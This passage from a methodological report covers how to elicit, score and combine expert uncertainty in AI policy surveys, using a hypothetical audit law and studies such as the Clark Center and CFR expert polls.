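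The number of bands affects the answers. In the Washington experiment, people given ten bands assigned some probability to 4.2 of them on average, while people given twenty assigned some to 6.4. If experts judging the audit law did the same, their answers would cover about 42 percentage points with bands 10 points wide and 32 with bands 5 points wide, so the second group would look more certain only because of the questionnaire.

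Newer comparisons are less favourable to bands. Leemann and colleagues showed about 3,600 online participants the results of 100 imaginary elections, half a second each, and asked them to describe the distribution in one of five formats. The researchers had chosen the distribution, so they knew the correct answer. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and summed it over four distributions.

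The best format, which the economist Charles Manski proposed, asks for the most likely value, a lower and an upper limit, and the chance of a result beyond each limit. It scored 0.28 (lower is better), compared with 0.65 for asking for the median and quartiles and 0.91 for placing 100 balls in bins. Only the quartile question produced overconfident answers, such as a standard deviation of 5.1 points when the true one was 6.4. When the true distribution was lopsided, people using the bins shifted their answers towards the middle of the scale.

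Falconer and colleagues warn that people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see, which may reconcile these results. The habit widens people's ranges, which brings them closer to the truth when they are overconfident, as they were about presidents, but makes their answers worse when they have just seen the whole distribution. Bands may therefore succeed partly because this habit offsets overconfidence. An even split over Saeri and colleagues' five levels of harm would give the catastrophic level 20%, close to the highest probabilities their experts reported.

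People who get bored with entering their answers can also appear more certain than they are. In *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions* (Crosetto and de Haan, 2023), 372 online workers copied distributions shown on the screen. With seven bands, people who typed numbers scored 64% for accuracy, those who moved sliders 70%, and those who drew a curve with the mouse 69%. With thirty bands, the scores fell to 20%, 26% and 52%, respectively. The same people then predicted New York's temperature two weeks ahead, using 31 bands. Of those using sliders, 8.5% put all of their probability into a single two-degree band, compared with 6.7% of those typing numbers and none of those drawing a curve. The people who chose a single band were probably not that certain of the temperature.

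For the audit law, Manski's five questions look like the best default. They resemble the four-step question but record separately the chance that the true value is below the lower limit and the chance that it is above the upper one, so they work for lopsided opinions. An expert might give a most likely cut of 10%, limits of 5% and 20%, a 5% chance of a smaller cut and a 20% chance of a larger one. Five to seven bands are a good alternative when opinions may have two peaks, and they don't need special software. But the participants in both newer studies were online workers reproducing something they had just seen, so nobody knows how well either format would work with AI experts forecasting the effects of a law.

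*More-Or-Less Elicitation* presents a computer program that has people make a series of choices instead of giving estimates, and keeps the range of values their choices have not ruled out. In four experiments, the program greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods that asked for values directly, and produced better best guesses.

### Drawing a range

Drawing an ellipse on a scale takes one movement, which makes it attractive for long questionnaires. In *Capturing Richer Information*, Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020) tested whether the ellipses' widths are meaningful. Forty people, mostly from the University of Nottingham, answered 63 questions this way on a touchscreen.

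Participants first copied the lifespans of pets from a chart, such as 15 to 20 years for a cat. The widths of the ellipses they drew had an average correlation of 0.89 with the widths of the ranges on the chart. Next they estimated the number of blue marbles in each row of a set, with some of the marbles hidden. When the visible rows differed from one another, participants widened their ellipses by the right amount. When marbles were hidden, they widened the ellipses by only about four-fifths of the right amount, so they were overconfident about what they couldn't see.

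Two experts who draw the same ellipse for the audit law could therefore mean different things. One might believe the law has a single effect but know only that it lies somewhere between 5% and 25%. The other might be quite sure the law would prevent 5% of cyberattacks and 25% of other incidents. The instructions need to specify whether the width should show uncertainty about a single effect or variation across types of incident.

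Drawn ranges are also useful for testing a questionnaire. People drew wider ellipses for double-barrelled questions and for words that Ellerby and colleagues had made up, so an unusually large average width can reveal a confusing item, but not an ambiguity that respondents don't notice. For example, when a question described a 10% recycling rate increasing "by 50%", some people apparently took this to mean 15% and others 60%, but there was no clear evidence that individuals widened their answers to cover both.

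Researchers can easily add the missing level of confidence. For *A structured elicitation method to identify key direct risk factors*, experts drew ellipses, gave a best estimate and stated how confident they were that the ellipse contained the truth. The researchers then converted the ranges to 80% confidence, as with the four-step question.

### Practice and test questions

Before asking about the law, a researcher can have experts give 80% ranges for ten facts they don't know, such as the year a company was founded, and then show them the answers. Someone whose ranges contained only five of the ten answers will probably give wider ones next time. In the experiment on presidents, people who had already worked with bands gave ordinary ranges that averaged 20.8 years wide, a third wider than the 15.6 years for people who hadn't. The ranges from bands were about 36 years wide, so much of the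 overconfidence remains after a short exercise.

The researcher can also correct the answers afterwards. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, propose a statistical model that adjusts experts' percentiles for overconfidence. Such corrections need past answers that the researcher can check, and for AI laws there are hardly any. The psychologist Jon Baron, in a comment in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), argues that overconfidence is a psychological problem and that no mathematical fix will work consistently.

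Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, without adjusting any expert's answers. For each test question, experts state their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a quantity in their field whose true value the researcher knows or will soon learn. If an expert is well calibrated, about one of 20 true values should fall below their 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and 50th, nine between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th.

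| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.0009 |

The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If *s*ᵢ is the share of true values in each column, *p*ᵢ the expected share and *N* the number of questions, it is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

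2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score, which is higher for narrower distributions, so that experts gain nothing by making every range very wide. In practice, an expert's influence depends mostly on the calibration score. Expert B, whose 90% ranges contained the truth 11 times out of 20, would have almost no influence on the result.

Other scoring rules can penalize experts for reporting their uncertainty honestly. In the study with drawn ellipses, the researchers calculated the share of each expert's 80% range that fell within the interval they accepted as correct, which rewards precision as much as calibration. If the accepted interval is 14 to 16, an expert who gives exactly that range scores 100%, while one who gives 10 to 20 scores 20%, although both ranges contain the truth.

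Writing test questions also reduces the number of experts available as respondents. For *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of an oyster parasite, two international specialists helped to write 15 test questions and so could not be respondents. A more serious difficulty in AI policy is finding questions that test the right skill. An expert may know how many companies published an outside evaluation last year and still have no idea what a compulsory audit would achieve. Superforecasters' record in geopolitics did not carry over to AI, so it would be risky to use 15 questions about company reports to decide whose opinion on the audit law counts. The researcher can still use the test questions to measure how often the panel's 80% ranges contain the true value, and publish that figure beside the forecasts.

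### Round numbers

People usually round their estimates, so the first expert's percentiles of 5, 15 and 25 may be less precise than they look. If this expert rounded to the nearest 5, the 10th percentile could be anything from 2.5 to 7.5 and the 90th anything from 22.5 to 27.5. The standard deviation would then be somewhere between 5.9 and 9.8, so reporting it as 7.80 would be misleading.

A person's other answers show how coarsely they round. If someone also answers 3%, 15% and 72%, their "10%" probably means something close to 10%. If all their answers are multiples of ten, "10%" could mean anything from 5% to 15%. Some people use only 0%, 50% and 100%, so their "50%" could mean anything from 25% to 75%.

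An answer of 50% can also mean "I have no idea". This is a particular problem in the last step of the four-step question, where the researcher uses the stated confidence to stretch the range. If the expert who gave 10 to 20 wrote "50%" only because the form required a number, the researcher has no basis for stretching the range to 7 to 23. A "don't know" option would prevent some of these answers.

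When experts distribute points over bands, rounding can erase the extremes. The first expert's exact distribution was 3, 23, 48, 23 and 3. An expert with the same opinion who thinks in steps of five will probably enter 0, 25, 50, 25 and 0, which adds up to 100. The researcher would then report that this expert saw no chance of the law increasing severe incidents. If that possibility matters to the legislature, the survey should ask about it separately, with answer options such as 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

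## How can experts show doubt about a policy verdict or their own probability?

An expert who is unsure how many severe incidents the audit law would prevent can give a range of percentages. It is harder to record doubt about a verdict such as "Congress should pass this law", because a verdict has no upper and lower limits and people can doubt it for different reasons. Suppose three experts hesitate over the law:

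- An engineer doesn't know what it would do, because there is so little experience of compulsory AI audits.
- An economist is fairly sure of its effects, but can't decide whether the added safety is worth the delay.
- A security researcher supports it because of a 10% chance of catastrophe without it, but doesn't trust the 10%.

A trial of audits could settle the engineer's doubt, but it wouldn't help the economist, who already has the facts. The security researcher needs better evidence about the danger.

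All three could tick the neutral midpoint, choose "unsure" or "don't know", or leave the item blank, and readers of the results could not tell them apart. An expert who is certain that the law would do exactly as much good as harm could also tick the midpoint.

These answers can be a large share of the results. In Karger and colleagues' survey of six economic policies, almost 30% of the economists neither supported nor opposed a job guarantee, compared with about 8% for retraining. Some may have wanted better evidence about guaranteed jobs, and others may have struggled to weigh full employment against waste.

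### Should a survey offer "don't know"?

*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) reports nine experiments in three household surveys, in which offering a "no opinion" option made the usable sample smaller without improving the remaining answers. The option appealed most to people with the least education and to those who answered in secret. Many survey researchers had thought it stopped people from inventing an opinion, but Krosnick and colleagues concluded that it mainly encourages satisficing, which here means skipping the mental work of forming an opinion.

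Many organisations stopped offering a "don't know" option, but those interviews took place around 1990, in person or by telephone. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) repeated the test online with 4,810 Americans, who said whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone could skip a question, and a random half also saw a "don't know" option. People without that option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, while people with it chose it or skipped 2,868 times, or 15% of the time. Letting people skip questions is therefore no substitute for offering "don't know".

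Offering a "don't know" option mattered most for the estate tax, where 38.5% chose it. Without the option, a majority favored repeal, but with it neither side had a majority. Among people who gave an opinion, the balance between support and opposition moved by only about one percentage point on average across the eight policies, which could easily be chance.

The effect was small on average but larger among badly informed people. Elkjær and Wlezien also asked five factual questions about politics. Among those who got at most one right, support for keeping the estate tax was close to 50% without a "don't know" option and 39% with it, probably because many of them had been guessing. Among those who got four or five right, the balance of opinion hardly changed, although they still chose "don't know" about a tenth of the time.

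AI experts resemble the well-informed group when the question is about their own subject. But a survey on AI policy soon covers topics outside it, such as strict liability. Suppose 40 members of a 50-person panel understand a liability proposal and 80% of them support it, while the other 10 guess and split evenly. The panel would show 74% support, and nobody could tell that a fifth of the answers were guesses.

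Experts are also busy, so satisficing is a real danger. A follow-up question reduces it, because "don't know" then takes as long as an answer. The follow-up could offer these reasons:

- "I don't know what the law would do."
- "I can't decide whether the benefits are worth the costs."
- "I don't trust my estimate of the risk."
- "I don't understand the proposal."
- "This is outside my field."

The option also changes how sure the remaining respondents appear. Elkjær and Wlezien asked everyone who gave an opinion how sure they were of it. Average sureness was 0.2 standard deviations higher in the group with a "don't know" option, and 0.6 higher for the estate tax. This is probably because the least sure people stopped giving opinions, not because anyone became surer. Average confidence is therefore not comparable between surveys with and without the option.

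### Economists who rate their own confidence

The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly polls more than 80 economists, split between a US and a European panel. Panellists vote on a statement, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" with "uncertain" in the middle, then rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The charts give more weight to confident votes. Since September 2022 the polls have used fixed terms for the size of an effect. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, "substantial" means large enough to matter for the behaviour in question.

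In the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, 38 economists responded to the statement that the use of AI over the next ten years would substantially raise growth in income per person in the US and Western Europe over the following two decades. Eighteen agreed, 19 were uncertain and one disagreed. Average confidence was 4.4 among those who agreed and 4.6 among those who were uncertain.

It is hard to say what 4.6 means for someone who is uncertain. Caroline Hoxby voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 10 and explained, "I am confident that this is uncertain." Richard Thaler voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 1 and commented, "Seems unlikely but who knows?" Hoxby was rating her confidence that nobody can yet know the answer, while Thaler seems to have been rating how strongly he leaned towards "disagree". Markus Brunnermeier and Larry Samuelson both agreed with the statement with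 a confidence of 8. Both were uncertain whether AI would do more for growth than the internet had, Brunnermeier with a confidence of 8 and Samuelson with a confidence of 1, though they may well have been in the same state of mind.

The comments also show that experts can vote "uncertain" for very different reasons. David Autor expected both scientific breakthroughs and social chaos, and didn't know which would outweigh the other. Eric Maskin thought AI would very probably raise growth a lot eventually, but perhaps not within ten years. The statement was about growth in the two decades after those ten years, so Maskin may have misread it, and without his comment his vote would look like doubt about AI.

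Conflicting values can also make experts uncertain about a policy statement. The Clark Center's *Regulating AI* asked the US panel whether potential harms from AI "are better assessed by market deployment" than by trying to slow AI down. An economist could be uncertain because nobody knows which harms deployment would reveal in time, or because it is hard to say how many people should suffer those harms first. The Clark Center gave its European panel the reverse statement, that slowing AI down is the better way to assess harms. Someone who thought both approaches equally poor could disagree with either version, so disagreement doesn't show which approach a panellist prefers.

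Confidence ratings seem to reflect knowledge of the subject. According to his Clark Center record, Chad Syverson answered "agree" to a statement about the finances of private companies, rated his confidence 3, and commented, "I would defer strongly to my accounting colleagues here." Sarsons and Xu (2021), in *Confidence Men?*, studied economists at top US universities. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The gender confidence gap in economics* (2021), they report that both men and women were less confident outside their own field. They also found that women were less confident than men, mainly on questions outside their field. Women's ratings were 0.22 points lower on average, and women were 7.3 percentage points less likely to choose a "strongly" option, which is a big difference given that only 19.8% of all answers were that extreme. Two equally knowledgeable economists may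 therefore give different ratings.

The confidence ratings also partly repeat the votes. pstblog (2016) analysed 7,024 votes and found that economists who agreed or disagreed strongly reported more confidence. Confidence also rose with distance from the panel's median view, but that result depended mainly on 25 votes. A high rating could reflect knowledge, temperament or strength of opinion, and nobody will be able to check the votes on growth for decades. Survey designers would learn more from two separate questions, such as "How well do you know the research on this?" and "How likely are you to change your answer if you read more of it?"

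### Sliders for the world in 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations also asked for confidence ratings in a survey that ran from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. Respondents used one slider to estimate how many actors could build frontier AI in 2035, from two or three at one end to dozens at the other. They used a second slider to estimate how coherent or fragmented international AI governance would be. After each estimate, they rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "not confident" to "extremely confident".

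The experts surveyed in Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* mostly agreed about governance. Their median score was 29 on a scale where 100 is fully coherent, and more than 80% gave a score below 50. They split on capabilities, with 46% expecting concentration and 54% expecting diffusion. Only 10% put the slider between 40 and 60.

The results page includes a chart of the confidence ratings, which Brandt and Segal sum up as "a high degree of epistemic humility". They think this reflects how hard it is to predict technology a decade ahead. So it seems that many respondents took a clear position on capabilities while admitting they could easily be wrong. Without the ratings, a reader would probably have taken positions so far from the middle as a sign of certainty. It would be useful to know whether the people at the two ends were more confident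 than those in the middle, as the economists with strong opinions were.

The middle of the capabilities slider could mean a world with perhaps ten frontier developers, even odds between the two extremes, or no idea. CFR made both sliders compulsory and offered no "don't know" option. Respondents with no idea could at least choose "not confident" afterwards, but those who gave even odds to the extremes had no good answer, because 50 also describes a world they considered unlikely.

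Brandt and Segal's shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, calls the future of frontier capabilities "highly uncertain" and points to the split among experts. But the experts could have split the same way even if they had all been extremely confident, so their confidence ratings are better evidence of uncertainty.

The survey then asked how much seven events would shift each estimate if they happened within three years. The events included a serious AI accident, a binding treaty, a conflict between the US and China, and large protests against AI. More than 70% thought an accident would make governance more coherent, and 9% expected it to have minimal effect. For protests, 44% expected more coherence and 35% expected minimal effect. More than 70% also expected a binding treaty to make governance more coherent, but this is nearly true by definition.

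An official can use these answers to see which news should prompt a fresh survey. They don't show how unsure anyone is today, because that also depends on how likely the events are. If an estimate is an average over what might happen, then

estimate now = *q* × (estimate if the event happens) + (1 − *q*) × (estimate if it doesn't),

where *q* is the probability of the event. Take an expert who scores coherence at 30 and would raise the score to 48 after an accident. If the expert thinks an accident has a 40% chance, three quiet years should lower the score to 18, so the 30 is almost certain to change a good deal. If the chance is 2%, three quiet years would lower it only to about 29.6. CFR didn't ask for the probabilities of the events. The shorter article nevertheless reports that over 70% of respondents consider an accident "the most likely trigger for change". They had said only what an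 accident would do if it happened.

### Can a probability be uncertain?

The security researcher who doubts their own 10% estimate might say "10%, but anywhere from 2% to 30%". This doubt about one's own probability is called second-order uncertainty.

One view is that the range adds nothing. Suppose the researcher thinks there are five chances in seven that the evidence, properly understood, supports 2%, and two chances in seven that it supports 30%. The probability of a catastrophe is then

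5/7 × 2% + 2/7 × 30% = 10%.

The 10% already reflects all of the researcher's doubt. If Congress has to vote today, and the law is worth its burden whenever the risk is above 5%, Congress should pass it whether or not the researcher is sure of the 10%.

A range around an expert's probability shows how easily new evidence would move it. For example, two auditors might each put the chance that the next audit will miss a dangerous capability at 10%, based on the share of past audits that missed one. The first has seen 10 audits with one miss, and the second has seen 1,000 with 100 misses. If the next audit misses something, the first auditor's probability rises to 2/11, or 18%, while the second's rises to 10.1%. If they describe their doubt about the long-run miss rate with a beta distribution, the first auditor's 80% range runs from about 1% to 23% and the second's from about 9% to 11%.

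The auditors also disagree about what comes after the next audit. With *m* misses in *n* audits, the chance that both of the next two audits miss something is

*m*(*m* + 1) / (*n*(*n* + 1)),

which is 1.8% for the first auditor and 1.0% for the second. So one probability is enough for a single event, but not for a series of events with the same unknown cause.

The range matters for a single decision too, if Congress can wait. If the law's net benefit is the risk in percentage points minus 5, passing it now is worth 10 − 5 = 5. If a study could show whether the right figure was 2% or 30%, Congress would pass the law only if it was 30%, and the expected benefit would be 2/7 × (30 − 5), or about 7.1. The study is worthwhile if the delay reduces the benefit by less than the difference, about 2.1. If the researcher's range had been 8% to 12%, the study would not have been worthwhile, because no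 result within that range could have changed the decision.

A survey that asks experts for a range of probabilities needs to explain what the range means. The most useful meaning is the set of probabilities that the expert might reasonably hold after learning more. Without an explanation, people who think one probability is enough can fairly object that a catastrophe by 2035 will either happen or not, so there is no "true" percentage for the range to contain.

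### How many people hold a range?

Ordinary people can answer such questions, and many have a range in mind. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, analysed the answers of 1,255 Americans aged 50 or over without dementia, who gave their percentage chance of developing it. An interviewer then asked whether the number was exact or rounded. People who had rounded could give a more exact number or a range.

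About 35% of respondents said that their first number was exact, 14% replaced a rounded number with a more exact one, and 47% held an imprecise probability. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide. The question's example ranges were 10 and 20 points wide, which may have influenced these figures. More educated people were more likely to hold imprecise probabilities, so the format may well suit experts.

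About 31% of those who gave a number first and a range afterwards chose a range that excluded the number. Giustinelli and colleagues assume that these people thought harder the second time. If so, a survey that stops at the first number records a hasty answer. The study also casts doubt on the idea that "50%" usually means "don't know". People who first answered 50% were no more likely than most others to hold a range, and their ranges were no wider.

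People were less often imprecise when they could assume a fact. Of those who gave their chance of buying long-term care insurance, 42% were imprecise. The share fell to 25% when they assumed they would never have dementia, and to 17% when they assumed they would. A survey about the audit law could ask for the risk first with no assumption, then assuming that auditors catch nine in ten dangerous capabilities. If most of the ranges shrink, the experts' doubt is largely about the auditors.

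People who answered "don't know" also got a follow-up question asking whether they were uncertain about the chances or meant something else. Those who were uncertain could then give a range. AI surveys could easily do the same.

### What would change your mind?

A range is one of three questions that a researcher could put to the security researcher.

| Question | Possible answer | Main weakness |
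|---|---|---|
| "What range of probabilities seems reasonable to you?" | "2% to 30%" | People may mean different things by "reasonable" |
| "If you studied this for a week, how far might your probability move?" | "One chance in four that it ends above 15%" | A week may be too short to learn anything |
| "What finding would reverse your verdict on the law?" | "Proof that auditors miss most dangerous capabilities" | Someone has to read and sort the answers |

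The range is the quickest to answer and the easiest to use in a calculation, but it doesn't show whether anyone can reduce the doubt. One expert might give 2% to 30% because they haven't read the existing evidence, and another might give the same range because there is no evidence. The question about a week's study separates these cases, because only the first expert would expect the week to change their estimate.

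To find out how much an expert's probability might change after a week of reading, the researcher should ask for the chance that it ends above one figure and the chance that it ends below another. Experts can reasonably expect their probability to move, but not in a known direction, since someone who is at 10% and expects to be at 15% after the reading should say 15% now. The researcher can also use the answers as a rough check for mistakes. For example, someone at 10% who sees an even chance of ending above 25% has made a mistake, because the average of their possible final probabilities would be above 12.5% even if all the others were zero.

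Neither question helps the economist much, because the economist's doubt isn't about a probability. The question about a reversal works for every kind of verdict. The engineer might answer "a trial in which auditors missed most of the planted faults", which a government could arrange. The economist might write "none", which suggests that the verdict depends on values. Or the economist might realise that a one-month delay would be acceptable, which a legislator could write into the law. A stubborn expert might also write "none", so a second question should ask why.

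An expert may say that proof that audits are useless would change their mind, yet be 99% sure that no such proof will appear. The researcher should therefore also ask how likely a good study would be to produce that finding. If the answer is 40%, the verdict is weak and the study is probably worth funding, even if the expert ticked "strongly agree" with a confidence of 9.

Nobody seems to have compared the three questions on a panel of AI experts. Until someone does, it is reasonable to ask for a range wherever a probability will go into a calculation, and to save the question about a reversal for the two or three policies closest to a decision. For long surveys, CFR's list of events is a version of the reversal question that is quicker to answer, since respondents only tick boxes. The list can't reveal an event the researchers hadn't thought of, so CFR followed it with an open question about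 missing events.

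## How should uncertainty and disagreement be combined and reported?

Suppose one expert expects the audit law to cut severe incidents by 10% and another expects 20%, and each expresses their uncertainty as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A legislator wants a single answer. The best guess is 15%, but the researcher also has to show how uncertain it is, and the two usual methods give different results.

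The first method is to average the percentiles. The experts' 10th percentiles are 3.6 and 13.6, which average 8.6, and the researcher does the same for every other percentile. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that when all the experts give normal curves, the result is also a normal curve, and its mean and standard deviation are the averages of the experts' values, here 15 and 5.

The second method pools the distributions by averaging the probabilities the experts give to each possible result. The individual variances average 25 and the variance of the two means is also 25, so the pooled variance is 50 and the standard deviation is 7.1. Half of the pooled variance comes from disagreement between the experts, which averaging the percentiles omits.

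The difference is largest at the extremes. The chance that the law cuts incidents by less than 5% is 2.3% with averaged percentiles and 8% with pooling.

### Noise or rival theories?

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the choice between averaging percentiles and pooling should depend on why the experts' answers differ. If the experts understand the law the same way and their numbers differ only through something like sampling error, the researcher should average percentiles so that the errors cancel. If they hold rival theories, the researcher should pool their answers to keep both theories.

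Suppose one expert expects a cut of 10% because they think developers will learn to hide dangerous capabilities from auditors, while the other expects 30% because they think developers can't. Both still have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each sees only a 16% chance that the cut will be between 15% and 25%. Pooling also gives that range a 16% chance, but averaging their percentiles gives it 68%, which neither expert believes.

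Howerton and colleagues examined this with simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Two of their four models assumed that immunity fades, and the other two that it lasts. The number of cases in a year tended to be either between 500 and 1,000 or between 1,500 and 2,000, but averaging the percentiles produced a distribution that peaked between 1,000 and 1,500. Pooling scored better on 84% of simulated outcomes. For the worst week of the epidemic, fading immunity hardly mattered, and the models differed mainly in how fast they assumed the disease spread. Averaging percentiles did better on 54% of these outcomes, and on 71% when the true speed was the average of the models' assumptions. These results are more an illustration of the argument than a test of it, because the simulated outcomes came from the same family of models as the predictions.

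### What accuracy research finds

If every expert is well calibrated, a pool of their distributions is too wide. Each expert's 5 points already allow for the chance of being wrong, so adding the disagreement between experts counts some of the same uncertainty twice. *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2022) therefore suggests removing the disagreement term, which improved forecasts of inflation. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compared pooling with averaging percentiles on professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. Averaging percentiles did better, even where the pool was already overconfident.

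In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) got a very different result from the data of 49 expert judgement studies. Averaged percentiles failed a test of accuracy at the 5% level in 28 studies, while equally weighted pools failed in only two. A perfectly accurate method would be expected to fail two or three of the 49 tests by chance.

The conflict may come partly from how the forecasts were scored, since Cooke's test gives no credit for a narrow distribution. The forecasters also differ in how much feedback they get. People who predict GDP every quarter soon learn how wrong they were, but most experts in other fields don't, and they tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) warns that averaging the percentiles of overconfident people can produce an overconfident result, and proposes a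 compromise between the two methods. However, *CALQA* (2026) cites a finding that averaged ranges were mostly too wide in M4, a forecasting competition.

The earlier evidence suggested that specialists' 80% ranges should be about 29% wider. That correction raises each expert's standard deviation in the first example from 5 points to 6.4, compared with 7.1 for the pool. Pooling can therefore make up for overconfidence, but only by luck, because the width it adds depends on how much the experts disagree. If both experts had said 15%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, pooling would have added no width.

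AI experts judging an untried law seem more like Cooke's experts than like professional economic forecasters, so pooling is probably the safer default. A researcher can also follow Howerton and colleagues' advice and check whether the choice of method affects the decision. For example, a legislature that would accept a 10% risk of the law being nearly useless can pass it under either method. If it would accept only a 5% risk, the two methods give different answers, and the legislature needs to know why the experts disagree.

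### What the economists were unsure about

Karger and colleagues used both approaches in their survey on AI and the economy. For their main results they took the median of each percentile separately, which also limits the influence of extreme answers. For annual GDP growth in the five years to 2030, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles were 1% and 4%. The pooled distribution was wider, from 0.7% to 4.6%. The researchers used it to study disagreement and don't present it as the most accurate forecast.

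They then split the pooled variance into four parts. The steps were:

1. Each economist gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth, first with no assumption about AI and then assuming rapid AI progress. They also gave the probability of rapid progress.
2. The researchers fitted a normal curve to each set of three percentiles.
3. From these curves they worked out what each economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate, treating the two as a single scenario.
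4. They removed economists whose answers could not fit together.
5. They pooled the rest and divided the variance, first by scenario and then by economist.

The third step relies on the same identity as the pool. If *p* is the probability of rapid progress, *m* a mean and *v* a variance, with *r* for rapid progress and *s* for slow or moderate progress, then

overall variance = *p* *v*ᵣ + (1 − *p*) *v*ₛ + *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*ᵣ − *m*ₛ)².

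Only *m*ₛ and *v*ₛ are unknown, and *m*ₛ follows from the overall mean. The results for two of the outcomes were:

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour-force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
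| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For growth, the economists' own uncertainty makes up almost 84% of the variance, so most of the variance would remain even if debate brought them all to the same central forecasts and the same probability of rapid progress. Debate could remove a larger share of the variance for participation in 2050, because disagreement accounts for about 40% of it.

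Economists disagree about AI progress despite the 0.3% figure. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. But the typical economist expects rapid progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point, so moving from 6.7% to 20% changes the growth forecast by about 0.1 points. The same disagreement would matter much more to people who expected rapid progress to triple growth.

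Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario also makes the 0.3% too low. The middle half of economists gave slow progress between 17% and 60%, and their median growth forecasts were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate. An economist who gives slow progress 17% will therefore expect about a quarter of a percentage point more growth than one who gives it 60%, purely because they disagree about AI. The method counts this as disagreement about the economy. On a rough calculation, correcting this would move about 2 percentage points of the variance from the second row of the table to the fourth, and disagreement about the economy would still be far larger.

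Karger and colleagues also note that each scenario combined progress in research, programming and robotics, so two people who assumed "rapid" progress may have imagined different machines. Some of the 16.1% could therefore be disagreement about AI. They think the effect is small, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same direction, with faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

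The answers they removed are more worrying. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions were incoherent, depending on the question and the year. For example, an economist might expect 2.5% growth overall, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but see a 20% chance of rapid progress and expect 7% growth if it happens. The last term of the formula is then about 5, but the whole variance is only 1.4, so *v*ₛ would have to be negative.

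Some of the people removed may have contradicted themselves, but others may have failed the check because a normal curve fits their forecasts poorly, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. An economist can reasonably see an 8% chance of 10% growth and otherwise expect about 2%. That 8% lies above the 90th percentile, so a normal curve fitted to three percentiles misses it, and the researchers would drop the economist. People who think rapid AI progress would transform growth are the most likely to fail this check, so removing them probably makes the pace of AI progress look less important than the full panel believed it was. It would help to repeat the analysis with a skewed curve and see how many of them could stay.

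A survey about the audit law could use the same method with two scenarios, one in which auditors catch most dangerous capabilities and one in which they miss most of them. If respondents disagreed widely about which scenario would happen, a trial of the auditors would be more useful than further argument about the law.

### When do ratings show a consensus?

The variance of ratings has no precise interpretation, so researchers often use a rule to decide when a panel agrees. Ojanen and colleagues took the two neighbouring answers with the most combined support and called the consensus high if that support reached 80%, medium at 70% and low at 60%. Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% to be exactly on it.

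Here are both rules applied to 40 imaginary experts who rate the audit law from 1 to 5:

| Judgement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Neighbouring answers | Distance from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0 | 18 | 18 | 4 | 0 | High consensus (90%) | No consensus (45% on the median) |
| Desirability | 2 | 5 | 25 | 6 | 2 | Medium consensus (77.5%) | Consensus (90% within one point, 62.5% on the median) |

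The first rule shows more agreement about feasibility, and the second shows more about desirability. Neither is mistaken, because the first measures whether most people's answers are close together, while the second also requires most people to give the same answer. Researchers should choose the rule before seeing the answers, since otherwise they could report whichever consensus looked better.

Whether a panel has reached consensus can depend on the rule used. Ojanen and colleagues report a high consensus that severe restrictions on larger AI models were "neutral to unlikely", because 41% of their experts chose "unlikely" and another 41% chose the midpoint. Under Saeri and colleagues' rule, there would be no consensus because only 41% chose the median answer. An official might well care whether a panel doubts something will happen or half its members have no view either way. Ojanen and colleagues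 publish the share of experts who gave each answer, so readers can see the difference.

Some of the apparent consensus can also come from the limits of the rating scale. When Saeri and colleagues asked how vulnerable various groups were to each risk, the experts reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". The experts may have found the extreme cases clearer. But two people who disagree about *how* extreme a case is must tick the same top box, whereas people who disagree about a moderate case can choose higher or lower ratings.

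### Should confident experts count for more?

Some researchers give more weight to experts who say they are sure, as the Clark Center does in its charts of economists' votes. This weighting can reverse a result, although it is appealing because an expert who has barely thought about audits shouldn't cancel out one who has studied them for years.

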